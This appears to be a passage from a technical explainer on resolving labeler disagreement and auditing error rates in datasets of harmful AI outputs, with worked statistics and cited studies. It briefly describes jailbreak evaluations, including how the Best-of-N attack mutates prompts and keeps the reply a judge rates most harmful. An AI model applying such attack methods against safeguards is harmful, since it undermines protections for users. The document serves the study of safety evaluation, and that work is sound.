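Suppose two labelers each miss 5% of harmful outputs and wrongly flag 1% of acceptable ones, all independently. If 2.4% of 100,000 outputs are harmful, the rate in Redwood's random snippets, the cautious rule catches 2,394 of the 2,400 harmful outputs. It also flags 1,942 acceptable ones, so 45% of its "harmful" labels are wrong. If 62% of the outputs are harmful, as in Redwood's tool-assisted training attacks, only about 1% of the "harmful" labels are wrong. The rule therefore works better for confirming attacks than for labeling ordinary traffic. It still misses any harmful output that no labeler flags.

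Redwood used caution only to break ties. When a training snippet had conflicting labels, Ziegler and colleagues applied these rules in order:

1. If a member of staff had labeled the snippet, use the staff label.
2. Otherwise, use the most common label.
3. If there is a tie, use the most injurious label, with Yes ahead of Unsure and Unsure ahead of No.

| Labels | Result | Deciding rule |
|---|---|---|
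| Staff No, contractors Yes and Yes | No | Staff label |
| Contractors Yes, No and No | No | Most common label |
| Contractors Yes and No | Yes | Tie |
| Contractors Yes, Unsure, No and No | No | Most common label |

Preferring staff labels is reasonable because staff wrote the definition, but it meant that no number of contractors could outvote a staff mistake. The last row shows a problem with counting Unsure separately from Yes, since Redwood treated both as injurious in training. If the team had merged them before counting, the vote would have been tied at two labels each and the snippet would have become a Yes. Few snippets can have been affected, because 89% of the training set had only one label.

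### Referral to a trusted reviewer

One method is to have two people label every item and a more trusted person decide when they differ. Redwood did this for its test data. The two labelers disagreed on 0.391% of random snippets and 10.2% of adversarial ones, so an adversarial snippet was about 26 times as likely to need the third person's decision.

Referral assumes that the reviewer is right and that at least one of the first two labelers notices each error. The second assumption fails when labelers make the same mistakes. If two labelers each miss a share *m* of harmful outputs, and their errors have correlation *r*, the share that both miss is:

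m² + r × m × (1 − m)

If each labeler misses 5% of harmful outputs (*m* = 5%) and their errors are independent, both miss 0.25% of harmful outputs. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, both miss about 1.7%. The table applies these rates to 2,450 injurious snippets, roughly the number in Redwood's random test set.

| | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both labelers catch the injury | 2,211 | 2,246 |
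| One misses it, so the reviewer decides | 233 | 163 |
| Both miss it, so nobody reviews it | 6 | 41 |

The correlated labelers disagree less often, so they look more reliable, but they jointly miss nearly seven times as many injuries. A better reviewer wouldn't help, because the 41 snippets that both labelers miss never reach the reviewer. Redwood's 391 disagreements on random snippets can't show which column is closer to the truth, because an unknown number of them were false alarms.

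Reviewers can also share an error with whoever proposed the label. In *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), two people checked the labels on each of 1,000 records of AI agents at work, and a third settled disagreements. They changed only five of the safe-or-unsafe verdicts. Among the 497 records finally labeled unsafe, they also revised 67 labels for the type of failure, or about 13%. But when three other people independently labeled 50 of the unsafe records, their answers on the type of failure differed from the audited labels 33% of the time. Some of this gap may be ordinary disagreement over similar categories, but a gap would also be expected if people tend to accept a plausible label they are shown.

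### Discussion until agreement

In *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias* (2024), labelers first voted separately. Each then reviewed the majority labels and flagged any they disputed. The group discussed the flagged items and those that everyone had labeled differently, with each objector explaining their objection. They usually reached agreement. If they couldn't, they recorded "No consensus." They used a separate label, "Cannot say," when they agreed that the clip didn't contain enough information.

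Discussion is expensive compared with collecting separate labels. If five people paid $15 an hour discuss one item for six minutes, the discussion costs $7.50. Five separate labels at $0.50 each cost $2.50.

Discussion can be worth the effort on questions with checkable answers. In *Cicero* (2018), crowd workers argued over several turns about a word-association task, and their individual accuracy rose from 66.7% to 98.8%. *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (2017) found that the average of four answers that small groups had agreed on was more accurate than the average of 5,180 individual answers. In such tasks, someone who knows the answer can often demonstrate it to the others. Discussion should also help when a labeler has overlooked a sentence or a clause of the rulebook, but it is less likely to settle a borderline case.

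*Judgment Sieve* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) tested discussion on ratings of toxic comments but did not compare it directly with voting. Groups discussed disputed comments and wrote new guidelines, which reduced disagreement by 11.2% on the most disputed tenth of comments. This is a modest gain, and it measures agreement rather than correctness. Chen and Zhang also cite evidence that discussion can fail when context is missing. They therefore recommend finding more context for comments that individual labelers find ambiguous, and discussing those on which confident labelers disagree.

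Discussion relies on the better argument winning, but a confident or senior person may talk the others into a mistake. Errors that nobody flags also remain, as they do under referral. Developers should save each person's first answer, because labels given after a discussion are no longer independent evidence.

### The Dawid–Skene model

Philip Dawid and Allan Skene proposed a model in 1979 that estimates how reliable each labeler is without knowing any of the correct answers. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) calls it one of the most influential models in crowdsourcing. It gives every labeler two error rates, one for harmful outputs and one for acceptable ones, and calculates the probability that an output is harmful:

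P(harmful | votes) = πH / (πH + (1 − π)A)

Here π is the estimated prevalence of harm. H is the probability of the observed votes if the output is harmful, found by multiplying the probabilities of each labeler's vote. A is the same product if the output is acceptable.

The method alternates between estimating the labelers' error rates and estimating the correct labels, because each estimate depends on the other. In this invented example, Priya, Ben and Carla label 100 outputs. "H" means a labeler flagged the output as harmful.

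| Priya | Ben | Carla | Outputs | Majority vote | Probability of harm after one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | H | H | 4 | Harmful | Over 99% |
| H | H | – | 8 | Harmful | 99% |
| H | – | H | 7 | Harmful | 99% |
| – | H | H | 1 | Harmful | 89% |
| H | – | – | 2 | Acceptable | 58% |
| – | H | – | 2 | Acceptable | 12% |
| – | – | H | 2 | Acceptable | 10% |
| – | – | – | 74 | Acceptable | 0.2% |

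The first guess is the majority vote, under which 20 of the 100 outputs are harmful, so π is 0.2. Judged against that guess, Priya caught 19 of the 20 harmful outputs (95%), Ben 13 (65%) and Carla 12 (60%). Each also flagged 2 of the 80 acceptable outputs (2.5%).

For the two outputs that only Priya flagged, H is 0.95 × 0.35 × 0.40 = 0.133, and A is 0.025 × 0.975 × 0.975 = 0.0238. The probability of harm is then 0.0266 / (0.0266 + 0.0190), or 58%, which overturns the majority vote. Ben and Carla miss so many harmful outputs that when they don't flag one, it is only weak evidence that the output is harmless. The new probabilities replace the majority vote in the next round, which raises the 58% to 78%. The rounds continue until the estimates stop changing.

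*Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) notes that this method can rely on votes alone only if at least three labelers do better than guessing. Its rounds can also settle on estimates that aren't the best fit.

Dawid–Skene can be much more accurate than majority vote when people miss harm more often than they raise false alarms. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated this pattern with three labels per item. Majority vote was right on 79.4% of items and Dawid–Skene on 88.1%. However, two of the twelve simulated labelers were wrong more often than right. In a version without those two, where errors were equally common in both directions, the advantage shrank to between 3.0 and 3.5 points.

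The model assumes that each item has one correct label. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, 2026) applied it to DICES, whose labelers gave their own views on whether conversations were safe. The model assigned a probability above 99% to a single label for 92% of the conversations in the larger set and 98% in the smaller one, although people had often disagreed about them. It did so by estimating that labelers recognized a safe conversation only 50–61% of the time, little better than chance. Kohli acknowledges that someone who believes in a single correct label could see this as the model working as intended. But these probabilities will mislead a developer who uses them to measure how contested an output is.

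Dawid–Skene also assumes that labelers err independently among outputs with the same correct label. If Ben and Carla miss the same outputs because they share a misreading, the model treats their agreement as two independent pieces of evidence. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, proved that this can keep the error rate from falling to zero however many judges are added, even if each is better than chance. They also had six AI models judge the toxicity of online comments. A plain vote matched the human majority 69% of the time. Weighting the votes by estimated reliability raised this to 72%, and a method that also modeled which judges tended to agree reached 79%.

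People who took the same training course may also make correlated errors, though probably in different patterns. Modeling the correlations helps only if the pattern of votes differs between harmful and acceptable outputs. If everyone marks a harmful reply as acceptable, just as they do thousands of harmless ones, the mistake can't be detected from the votes.

### Separating severity from difficulty

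Dawid–Skene treats every harmful output as equally hard to recognize. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes an extension called GLAD, in which the probability of a correct label depends on both the labeler and the item:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−ability × ease))

In GLAD, a labeler with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time on an item with an ease of 1, but only 55% of the time when the ease is 0.1. The model can therefore attribute a mistake to the difficulty of the item instead of to the labeler.

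Some labelers understand an output perfectly well and simply require more before they call it harmful. Rasch models, which come from educational testing, treat this as a difference in severity. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, used one on social media comments that people had rated by answering ten questions about disrespect, insult, calls for violence and similar features:

ln(p_k / p_(k−1)) = θ − δ − α − τ_k

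The left side compares the chance that a rater chooses answer *k* with the chance that they choose the next milder answer. It rises with θ, the hatefulness of the comment. It falls with δ, the difficulty of the question, which is higher for genocide than for disrespect, and with τ_k, the height of that step on the answer scale. It also falls with α, the rater's severity, so a more "severe" rater flags less, contrary to the usual meaning of the word.

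If θ − δ is 1 and τ is 0 for a yes-or-no question, a rater with a severity of 0 says yes 73% of the time, and one with a severity of 2 says yes 27% of the time. They will disagree on about 61% of such comments. A majority vote would depend on which of them was on the panel, whereas the Rasch model adjusts for both raters' severity and estimates one θ for the comment. The developer can then choose the value of θ at which a comment counts as harmful.

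A single correction for each rater's severity works if the rater is equally strict about every subject. Sachdeva and Boudol compared nine AI models with the people who had rated the original comments, and all nine flagged more readily than the median person. But all nine were readier to flag comments about Muslims than their overall severity predicted, and most were less ready to flag comments about gay people. A single correction would leave these systematic errors in place.

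The model also measures each rater's severity only relative to other raters, so it can't show that all of them are too lenient unless the person responsible for the policy rates some of the same items. High agreement can't replace that check. The AI models had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.758 on the question about violence, even though the steps of its answer scale were out of order, so a higher answer did not reliably indicate a more violent comment.

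### Keeping every vote

A developer can instead store all the votes and report, for example, that 30% of people called a reply harmful. This method assumes the panel represents the people whose views matter, and it keeps careless answers in the data alongside sincere ones.

Teaching a model how people disagree also takes many labelers. Using a language task with 100 labels per item, Kohli found that about 10 labels per item were enough to teach a model the approximate split of opinion. The model needed 20 to 50 to learn which items divided people most.

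In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Lam and colleagues (2022) found a way to work with fewer raters per comment. They trained a model to predict how each person in a pool of 17,280 would rate a new comment, using 107,620 comments, each rated for toxicity by five people from that pool. The developer then specifies a jury, such as six men and six women with a given racial mix. The system draws many juries that fit the description, predicts each juror's rating, averages the ratings within each jury, and takes the median of these averages as the verdict.

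Eighteen moderators of online communities each designed a jury. On average, the juries had 2.9 times the dataset's share of non-white jurors and 31.5 times its share of non-binary jurors, and they changed 14% of the classifier's verdicts. Using the median protects the verdict if the model misjudges a few jurors, but Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that it offers less protection against systematic errors that affect most jurors.

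### Should there be a single reference label?

Critics of majority voting argue that it makes a contested judgment look like a fact. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on labeling, calls it a primary site of demographic discrimination because it discards minority views as noise. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) gives the example of older adults, who may see remarks about aging differently from the mostly younger crowd workers who outvote them. This can affect much of a dataset. In the data that *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* examined, the three labelers disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts. The paper concedes that a two-to-one split may also mean that one labeler misread the post.

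The main reply to these critics is that a system must still answer or refuse. Gordon and colleagues share the critics' concern, but they accept that a classifier has to represent some people's views more than others'. Storing the votes doesn't avoid this choice. If 30% of people call a reply harmful, the developer still needs a cutoff to decide whether to block it. A cutoff of 50% is majority vote, and a cutoff just above zero is the most cautious. But with stored votes, a developer can choose different cutoffs for a children's tutor and a tool for novelists without paying for new labels.

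Adversarial training needs prescriptive labels, and there is a strong case for using a single reference label for these. A Redwood labeler who overlooked that Alex was dead, for example, made a mistake rather than expressing a minority view that should be preserved. *Web(er) of Hate* considers a single reference label appropriate for prescriptive labeling but counterproductive for descriptive labeling.

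The critics are right that voting is a poor way to make policy, because the result depends on who was working that day. If one group repeatedly objects to replies that the definition permits, its votes are a reason to reconsider the definition. Changing the definition would affect every similar reply, whereas giving the group more seats on a panel would change only close verdicts.

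## Auditing labels to estimate their error rate

After adjudication has given every item one label, a developer still needs a relabeling audit to estimate how many of those labels are wrong. In the audit, more careful people label a sample of the items again. This checks the labels already in the dataset, unlike seeding items with known answers, which tests the labelers.

How often labelers disagree doesn't measure their error rate, because they can make the same mistake, and they can disagree on borderline cases without either being wrong. But for items where the definition determines the correct label, disagreement gives a minimum error rate. If two people give such an item different yes-or-no labels, exactly one of them is wrong, so if they disagree on 10% of these items, at least 5% of the labels are wrong.

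### Running the audit

A sound audit has five steps.

1. Group the items by their current label and draw a random sample from each group.
2. Hide the current label, and any model's verdict, from the auditors.
3. Choose auditors who know the definition better than the original labelers did, and give them more time.
4. Have at least two auditors label each item separately, and settle their disagreements before anyone looks at the original labels.
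5. Multiply the error rate in each group by the group's size, and report an interval with every estimate.

Convenient samples are often not random. In *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026), a researcher relabeled 10% of the items an AI judge had labeled, without seeing its verdicts. One file was sorted by category, so the audited part covered only one category and missed the ones that turned out to be most common.

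Auditors who can see the current label may simply accept it, as may have happened in the ATBench audit by Li and colleagues. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, a study of well-known test sets, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) showed reviewers the current label and an alternative in random order, so reviewers couldn't tell from the order which label was current.

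In the same study, crowd workers spent about 5 seconds on each image and experts about 67 seconds, partly because the experts looked up unfamiliar categories. Both groups found that about 42% of a set of suspect labels were wrong. But the experts were more likely to reject both the original label and the alternative, while the crowd workers more often chose the alternative. The experts initially agreed on only 77% of images and discussed the rest until they reached a consensus.

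### A worked example

Suppose a dataset has 100,000 outputs, of which labelers marked 3,000 harmful and 97,000 acceptable. Auditors relabel 500 from each group.

| Original label | Outputs | Audited | Found wrong | Estimated wrong labels | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 3,000 | 500 | 50 (10%) | 300 false positives | About 225 to 390 |
| Acceptable | 97,000 | 500 | 2 (0.4%) | 388 false negatives | About 50 to 1,400 |

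In all, about 688 labels are wrong, or 0.7% of the dataset. Dividing the 52 errors by the 1,000 audited items, without weighting the groups by size, would give 5.2%.

The overall error rate is only 0.7%, but the labelers missed a much larger share of the harmful outputs. If 300 of the 3,000 "harmful" labels are wrong, 2,700 are right. Adding the 388 harmful outputs that labelers passed gives 3,088 harmful outputs in total, so the labelers missed about 13% of them.

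That 13% is very uncertain because it depends on two errors, each of which stands for 194 outputs. If the auditors had drawn one more missed output, the estimate would have been 18%. The interval of about 50 to 1,400 missed outputs means labelers may have missed as few as 2% of harmful outputs or as many as a third.

A larger sample narrows the interval, but slowly. If the auditors checked 5,000 of the acceptable outputs and found 20 wrong, the estimate would still be 388, with an interval of about 240 to 600. At $5 per expert label, this audit would cost $25,000 even with one auditor per item.

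Auditors can save work by sampling more heavily where errors are likely. Suppose a classifier flags 5,000 of the outputs labeled acceptable as suspicious. Auditors check 400 of these and find 24 wrong, which implies about 300 missed harmful outputs in the group. They also check 600 of the other 92,000 and find none wrong. The estimate for the suspicious group is fairly precise, but zero errors in 600 checks is still consistent with up to about 560 missed outputs among the 92,000.

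If auditors sample some groups more heavily than others, they have to correct for this when they calculate the result. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) audited an AI judge of whether attacks on language models had succeeded. Because 40% of the audit sample came from cases of disagreement, the researchers decided before labeling to weight the results by how they had drawn the sample. Two of them labeled every response and settled 227 disagreements before comparing their answers with the judge's.

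The judge's weighted accuracy was 88.0%, with an interval of 85.3% to 90.5%, just short of the 90% the researchers had predicted. Most of its errors were failed attacks that it marked as successful. On attacks from one dataset, the researchers agreed with only 58% of the judge's "successful" labels, though it missed few real successes. A developer who saw only the 88% would not know that the judge's "harmful" labels needed checking much more than its "acceptable" ones.

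### Choosing what to review and when to stop

*Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) presents a more efficient way to allocate reviews. Lin, Krever and colleagues tested it mainly on wildlife records from Kenya, where labels affect payments for conservation. The method tracks the direction of errors as well as their number, because mistaking cattle for a lion inflates a measure of biodiversity much more than confusing two common species does.

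To estimate an overall error rate, the method gives most of its reviews to groups in proportion to this quantity:

unreviewed items × √(e × (1 − e))

Here *e* is the predicted error rate in the group. In the worked example, the formula gives 900 for the harmful group and about 6,100 for the acceptable group. About 87% of the reviews should therefore go to outputs labeled acceptable, instead of half. The method also spreads some reviews across all groups in proportion to their size, in case the predictions are wrong.

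Auditors often check the results as they go and may be tempted to stop when the error rate looks low. An ordinary 95% interval doesn't allow for this, because each additional check is another opportunity for the rate to look low by luck. Lin and colleagues use intervals that stay valid no matter when the auditor stops. On 33,403 wildlife labels, their method typically needed 603 reviews to estimate the error rate to within 2 percentage points, while an earlier method with the same guarantee needed 4,021.

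A margin of 2 points is too wide for rare harm. In the worked example, it would amount to 2,000 outputs, when the dataset contains only about 3,000 harmful ones. Developers should therefore set a target for the number of harmful outputs missed instead of the overall error rate, and expect to need many more reviews.

### When the auditors are wrong

Auditors make mistakes too, and these matter most when true errors are rare. If auditors wrongly overturn a share *f* of correct labels and fail to overturn a share *m* of wrong ones, the corrected error rate is:

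(observed rate − f) / (1 − f − m)

If *f* is 0.2% and *m* is 10%, the estimate for the harmful group in the worked example rises slightly, from 300 false positives to 327. The estimate for the acceptable group falls from 388 missed outputs to 216, because one of the two errors the auditors found there would probably be their own mistake. If they wrongly overturned 0.4% of correct labels, both could be mistakes by the auditors.

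A developer can reduce *f* with little work by having new auditors review every overturned label, since the example has only 52. This wouldn't catch errors that the first auditors missed, so the new auditors should also review a random sample of the labels that the audit upheld, mixed in with the overturned ones so that the new auditors can't tell them apart.

Auditors' answers vary by chance even when they have no consistent bias, so the true uncertainty is larger than the sample size alone would indicate. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) simulated audits in which the majority of three raters decided each reference label. Intervals that allowed for variation among raters contained the target value 95.8% of the time, compared with 93.4% for intervals that ignored this variation. Adding two more raters only when the first three disagreed made the intervals slightly narrower and required an average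 of 3.6 raters per label.

### Audits of harm datasets

Published audits of harm labels rarely follow this procedure. *CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which two AI models argue over whether a reply violates written safety policies and a third gives the verdict. The team compared the system's verdicts with the labels in samples from eight datasets, and three human auditors reviewed cases where the two differed. The team changed a label only if all three auditors agreed with the system's reasoning.

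The audit flipped 22 of 150 labels (14.67%) in the BeaverTails sample and 39 of 270 (14.44%) in the ToxicChat sample. These samples are small, so even if they were random, the 95% confidence interval for the BeaverTails error rate would run from about 10% to 21%.

Suleymanov and colleagues describe looking for harmful replies labeled safe, but most of the label changes in BeaverTails and ToxicChat were from harmful to acceptable. ShieldGemma 9B, a classifier that marked few BeaverTails replies as harmful, matched 18% of the original labels and 33% of the revised ones. That gain equals about 22 labels, so nearly all the BeaverTails changes must have been from harmful to acceptable. A similar calculation suggests that about three-quarters of the ToxicChat changes were too. One BeaverTails reply originally labeled unsafe described foxglove, a garden plant, and warned that it can be toxic. On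 HarmBench, the auditors found errors in the opposite direction, including a realistic bomb threat labeled safe.

The flip rates are not estimates of label error. The auditors did not review items on which CourtGuard agreed with the dataset, so any mistakes the two shared remained. Requiring unanimity also leaves errors uncorrected. If each of the three auditors independently recognizes 90% of errors, all three will recognize only 73%. However, the auditors read CourtGuard's reasoning before deciding, which may have persuaded them to flip labels they would otherwise have kept.

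The estimated error rate also depends on the denominator. One version of CourtGuard matched 75% of the original BeaverTails labels, so it disputed about 38 of the 150. If those were the labels the auditors reviewed, the 22 they flipped were 58% of that group. Applying 58% to the whole dataset would greatly exaggerate its errors, because disputed labels are more likely to be wrong. Dividing the 22 flips by all 150 labels gives 14.67%, but this treats every unreviewed label as correct.

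Many of the flipped labels had followed the dataset's own definition, so they were not errors in that sense. Suleymanov and colleagues applied policies from OpenAI and MLCommons, an industry group, and they acknowledge that the original labels often reflected different rules. For example, some ToxicChat items had a toxic prompt but no reply. These count as acceptable if the policy covers only replies, although the original label may have been right about the prompt.

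Such an audit also favors the system used to choose the items. Every label change turned one of CourtGuard's apparent mistakes into a correct answer, raising one version's accuracy on BeaverTails from 75% to 89%. The accuracy of WildGuard, a classifier that wasn't used to select labels for review, rose from 80% to 89%. An audit of random items could have raised or lowered either score.

Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, relabeled far more data to build a benchmark called GuardZoo. They took 32,460 items from nine datasets, including BeaverTails, ToxicChat and WildGuardMix, and had three AI models label each one using a new list of 15 kinds of harm. If the models agreed completely, their answer became the label. People labeled the remaining 12,327 items. Models alone therefore produced 62% of the labels, although the paper describes the benchmark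 as human-annotated.

The 12,327 disputed items make up 38% of GuardZoo, but this isn't an error rate either. An item was disputed if the models disagreed with one another about whether it was safe or which kinds of harm it involved, whatever its original label. Mo and colleagues don't report how many original labels they changed. They inspected random samples of new human labels every day, which could have provided an error rate for those labels, but they don't publish one. They also don't report checking a random sample of the items on which the models agreed.

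The 2023 Docta study of data for training harmless models reported finding and fixing label errors in an average of 6.16% of items across 11 datasets. Software selected the suspect labels, so the figure excludes errors the software missed and may include correct labels it changed by mistake.

| Audit | Labels in the set | Labels that people reviewed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails, by Suleymanov and colleagues | 150 | Only those a model disputed | 22 flipped, nearly all to acceptable |
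| ToxicChat, by Suleymanov and colleagues | 270 | Only those a model disputed | 39 flipped, mostly to acceptable |
| GuardZoo, by Mo and colleagues | 32,460 | 12,327 on which three models did not fully agree | No error rate for the original labels |
| ATBench, by Li and colleagues | 1,000 | All, with the proposed labels visible | 5 verdicts changed |

None of these audits gives a sound estimate of how many harmful outputs the original labelers missed. To get one, a developer would have to draw a random sample of the items labeled acceptable and have people judge them without seeing the original labels or a model's classifications.

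### Finding errors with confident learning

Confident learning is a method for finding probable label errors by comparing each label with the prediction of a model that was not trained on it. The developer splits the data into parts, trains a model on all but one, and uses it to predict the labels in the remaining part. Repeating this for each part gives every item a predicted probability of harm.

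The method then sets a threshold for each label. The threshold for "harmful" is the average predicted probability of harm among items labeled harmful. If an item labeled acceptable reaches that threshold, the method counts it as a probable false negative. It finds probable false positives in the same way, using the average predicted probability of "acceptable" among items labeled acceptable.

Separate thresholds for each label are useful when harm is rare. Suppose a model gives items labeled harmful an average probability of harm of only 40%, and gives one item labeled acceptable a probability of 45%. Checking only which label is more probable would not flag that item, because its probability of harm is below 50%. Confident learning would flag it because 45% is above the 40% average. The counts of flagged items also provide an estimate of how many errors run in each direction, and people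 can review the most suspicious items first.

Northcutt and colleagues used this method on ten common test sets of images, text and audio. Five crowd workers checked each flagged item, except in the two largest sets, where they checked a sample. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three workers agreed with it. Only 51% of the flagged labels were wrong, so replacing all of them automatically would have changed many correct ones. The estimated error rate averaged at least 3.3%, ranging from 0.15% for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to about 10% for QuickDraw, a set of doodles.

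Correcting the errors hardly changed the overall ranking of 34 image classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, but it sharply changed their ranking on the 1,428 images for which reviewers had agreed on a better label. On those images, the large model NASNet fell from first to 29th, and the small model ResNet-18 rose from last to first. NASNet gave the original, wrong label for 20% of them and ResNet-18 for 7%, which suggests that the larger model had learned more of the labelers' systematic errors.

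Selection may explain part of the reversal, because an image could enter this group only if another model, ResNet-50, had favored a different label. Northcutt and colleagues also calculated that, with corrected labels, ResNet-18 would overtake ResNet-50 if mislabeled images made up 9% of the test set instead of 2.9%. These classifiers are old, but the result shows how a developer could choose the wrong model by trusting a test set with many label errors. Such errors are also more common among items that models fail.

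### Mistakes that labelers share

Confident learning assumes that the chance of a label error depends only on an item's correct label. This assumption fits harm labels poorly, because labelers miss an implied injury far more often than a stabbing.

Suppose labelers mark 98% of snippets with a certain kind of implied injury as acceptable. A model trained on their labels will give the next such snippet about a 98% chance of being acceptable. The wrong labels match the model's predictions, so the method doesn't flag them. The 2% of labels that are right don't match, so the method may flag them as errors. If it does, software that corrects labels automatically would remove the only correct labels for this kind of injury.

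A model trained on other data may flag the mistake, but only if it hasn't learned the same one in its own training. For example, if GuardZoo's three models all made the same mistake, its procedure would accept the wrong answer without human review.

Automatic detection can miss most of a dataset's label errors, as it did in ImageNet. When experts reviewed a random sample of images that confident learning had not flagged, they judged 16% of the labels wrong, compared with 41% among flagged images. But 89% of all images were unflagged, so they contained about three-quarters of the errors. Northcutt and colleagues raised their estimate of ImageNet's label error rate from 6% to nearly 20%. Much of the increase came from images that fitted more than one label, and the experts replaced the label with the model's suggestion for only 3.2% of the unflagged images.

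The only way to find such errors is to check a random sample of unflagged items. The auditors should not have taken the same training course as the original labelers, and they should include the person responsible for the definition. These checks also need large samples. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* reports a check of 29 conversations that found four missed cases, or 14%. The interval ran from 5.5% to 30.6%, which is still too narrow because all 29 conversations came from one part of the dataset.

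## Why adversarial search collects mislabeled and borderline cases

Adversarial search collects a classifier's apparent failures, which are outputs where the classifier and the label disagree. Confident learning uses the same kind of disagreement to find label errors. If a classifier passes an output labeled "harmful," the developer sees an apparent failure, but the label may be wrong. Retraining makes real failures rarer without correcting the labels, so label errors make up a growing share of what the search finds.

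### The selection effect

Suppose a search keeps only the items on which the classifier and the label conflict. Let π be the share of wrong labels in the original pool, c the fraction of those wrong labels that survive the search, and f the fraction of all items that survive. In a pool of N items, N × π × c wrong labels survive, out of N × f survivors. Dividing the first number by the second gives the share of survivors whose label is wrong:

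error share = π × c / f

As the classifier improves, f falls. Unless c falls just as fast, the error share rises.

Suppose a pool contains 2,200 outputs labeled "harmful," of which 2,000 are harmful and 200 are harmless but mislabeled. The classifier correctly passes 150 of the 200 harmless outputs.

| Harmful outputs the classifier misses | Real failures | Label errors | Apparent failures | Error share |
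|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 200 | 150 | 350 | 43% |
| 1% | 20 | 150 | 170 | 88% |
| 0.1% | 2 | 150 | 152 | 99% |

In the first row, π is 9.1% (200 of 2,200), c is 75% and f is 15.9% (350 of 2,200), which gives 43%. From the first row to the last, the classifier's miss rate falls by a factor of 100, but the number of apparent failures falls only from 350 to 152, of which two are real.

The example assumes that the classifier keeps passing the same 150 outputs. If it learned to copy the labelers' mistakes, its conflicts with their labels would disappear, along with the evidence that those labels were wrong. The search also misses any harmful output that both the labelers and the classifier passed, because the two agree.

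Automated attacks make the problem worse because they can collect so many outputs. Suppose an AI judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000, independently each time. An attack that collects 1,000 harmless replies has a 63% chance of at least one false success, and an attack that collects 10,000 is almost certain to get one.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested five attacks on four open-weight models and had people check 6,642 replies that an AI judge had counted as successes. One of the attacks, Best-of-N, makes small random changes to a prompt, collects up to 10,000 replies and keeps the one that a judge rates most harmful. The audit found that, for this attack in particular, much of the apparent success came from replies that the judge had wrongly counted as harmful.

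The paper reports 1,437 harmful replies (78%) and 5,205 harmless ones (22%). The percentages appear to be swapped, since the paper also says that replies became scarcer with each step up its five-point harm scale. If the counts are right, people rejected 78% of the apparent successes. This figure depends on which attacks and models the researchers chose, so it is not a general rate for AI judges.

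### Photographs that every classifier gets wrong

The largest direct measurement comes from image recognition. In *Hard or Mislabeled?* (November 2026), Guo ran 66 classifiers on ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs and kept the photographs that a given number of classifiers got wrong. People have relabeled the full set twice since ImageNet's release, and according to the newer relabeling, 11.1% of the original labels are wrong.

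| Photographs kept | Share of all photographs | Share with a wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 11.1% |
| One standard classifier got them wrong | About 24% | 28% |
| At least 50 of 66 classifiers got them wrong | 11.5% | 42% |
| All 66 classifiers got them wrong | 3.8% | 61% |

Each time the number of survivors halved, the share of wrong labels rose by a factor of about 1.4. According to the formula, only about 21% of the wrong labels survived in the last row, because for the other 79% at least one of the 66 classifiers gave the same wrong answer as the label. But fewer than 2% of the correctly labeled photographs survived, so the wrong labels still came to dominate.

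Another 26% of the surviving images had a correct label but showed several objects, so more than one answer was defensible. Only 11% were correctly labeled photographs of a single object that no classifier could identify, which is what someone searching for hard images hopes to find.

Even when few labels in a dataset are wrong, adversarial search can collect a high share of mislabeled cases. In CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures sorted into ten categories, only 0.8% of the test labels are wrong. Guo searched for pictures that a group of highly accurate classifiers all got wrong. The strictest searches left between 13 and 36 pictures, and about half of them had wrong labels.

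The 61% comes from sorting photographs into categories, which is a different task from judging harm, so it does not predict the figure for a safety dataset. The formula applies to both tasks, but the values of π, c and f will differ.

### When the effect doesn't appear

Guo also describes two datasets that don't fit the pattern. The first is ImageNet-A, a set of web photographs that its makers chose because standard classifiers got them wrong. One person who hadn't seen any model's answers judged 10% of 140 labels wrong, no more than in ImageNet as a whole. This person found another 60 photographs too unclear to judge, so the true share of wrong labels among all 200 could be from 7% to 37%.

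The low figure probably has two causes. First, the classifier could choose among only 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, so it couldn't confuse an object with something in the other 800. That mistake was about as common for correctly labeled photographs as for mislabeled ones, so preventing it left fewer survivors without raising the share with wrong labels. When Guo applied a similar rule to ImageNet's own photographs, 24% of the survivors had wrong labels, far below the 60% expected from the general pattern. Second, people went through ImageNet-A's survivors and selected clear photographs of single objects.

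The second exception is AdVQA, a set of questions that people wrote about pictures to fool a model. Guo counted a question as disputed if no more than four of its ten annotators gave the same answer. By this measure, 10.5% of AdVQA's questions were disputed, compared with 19.2% in VQA v2, an ordinary set of such questions. Yet within VQA v2, about 66% of the questions that six models all failed were disputed.

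At least two more people checked each AdVQA question, and those that couldn't be answered from the picture were dropped. Guo proposed this explanation only after seeing the result, and the two datasets also differ in their pictures and question writers. But the explanation fits ImageNet-A, where people also checked the images that remained after filtering before anyone counted them as failures.

### Evidence from text

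Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, studied a filter that makes tests harder by removing examples that are easy for a chosen model. In two of their four datasets, the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and five crowd workers had labeled each example. The workers had agreed less often on the examples that the filter kept than on the full set, and agreement on the kept examples was lower when the filter used a stronger model.

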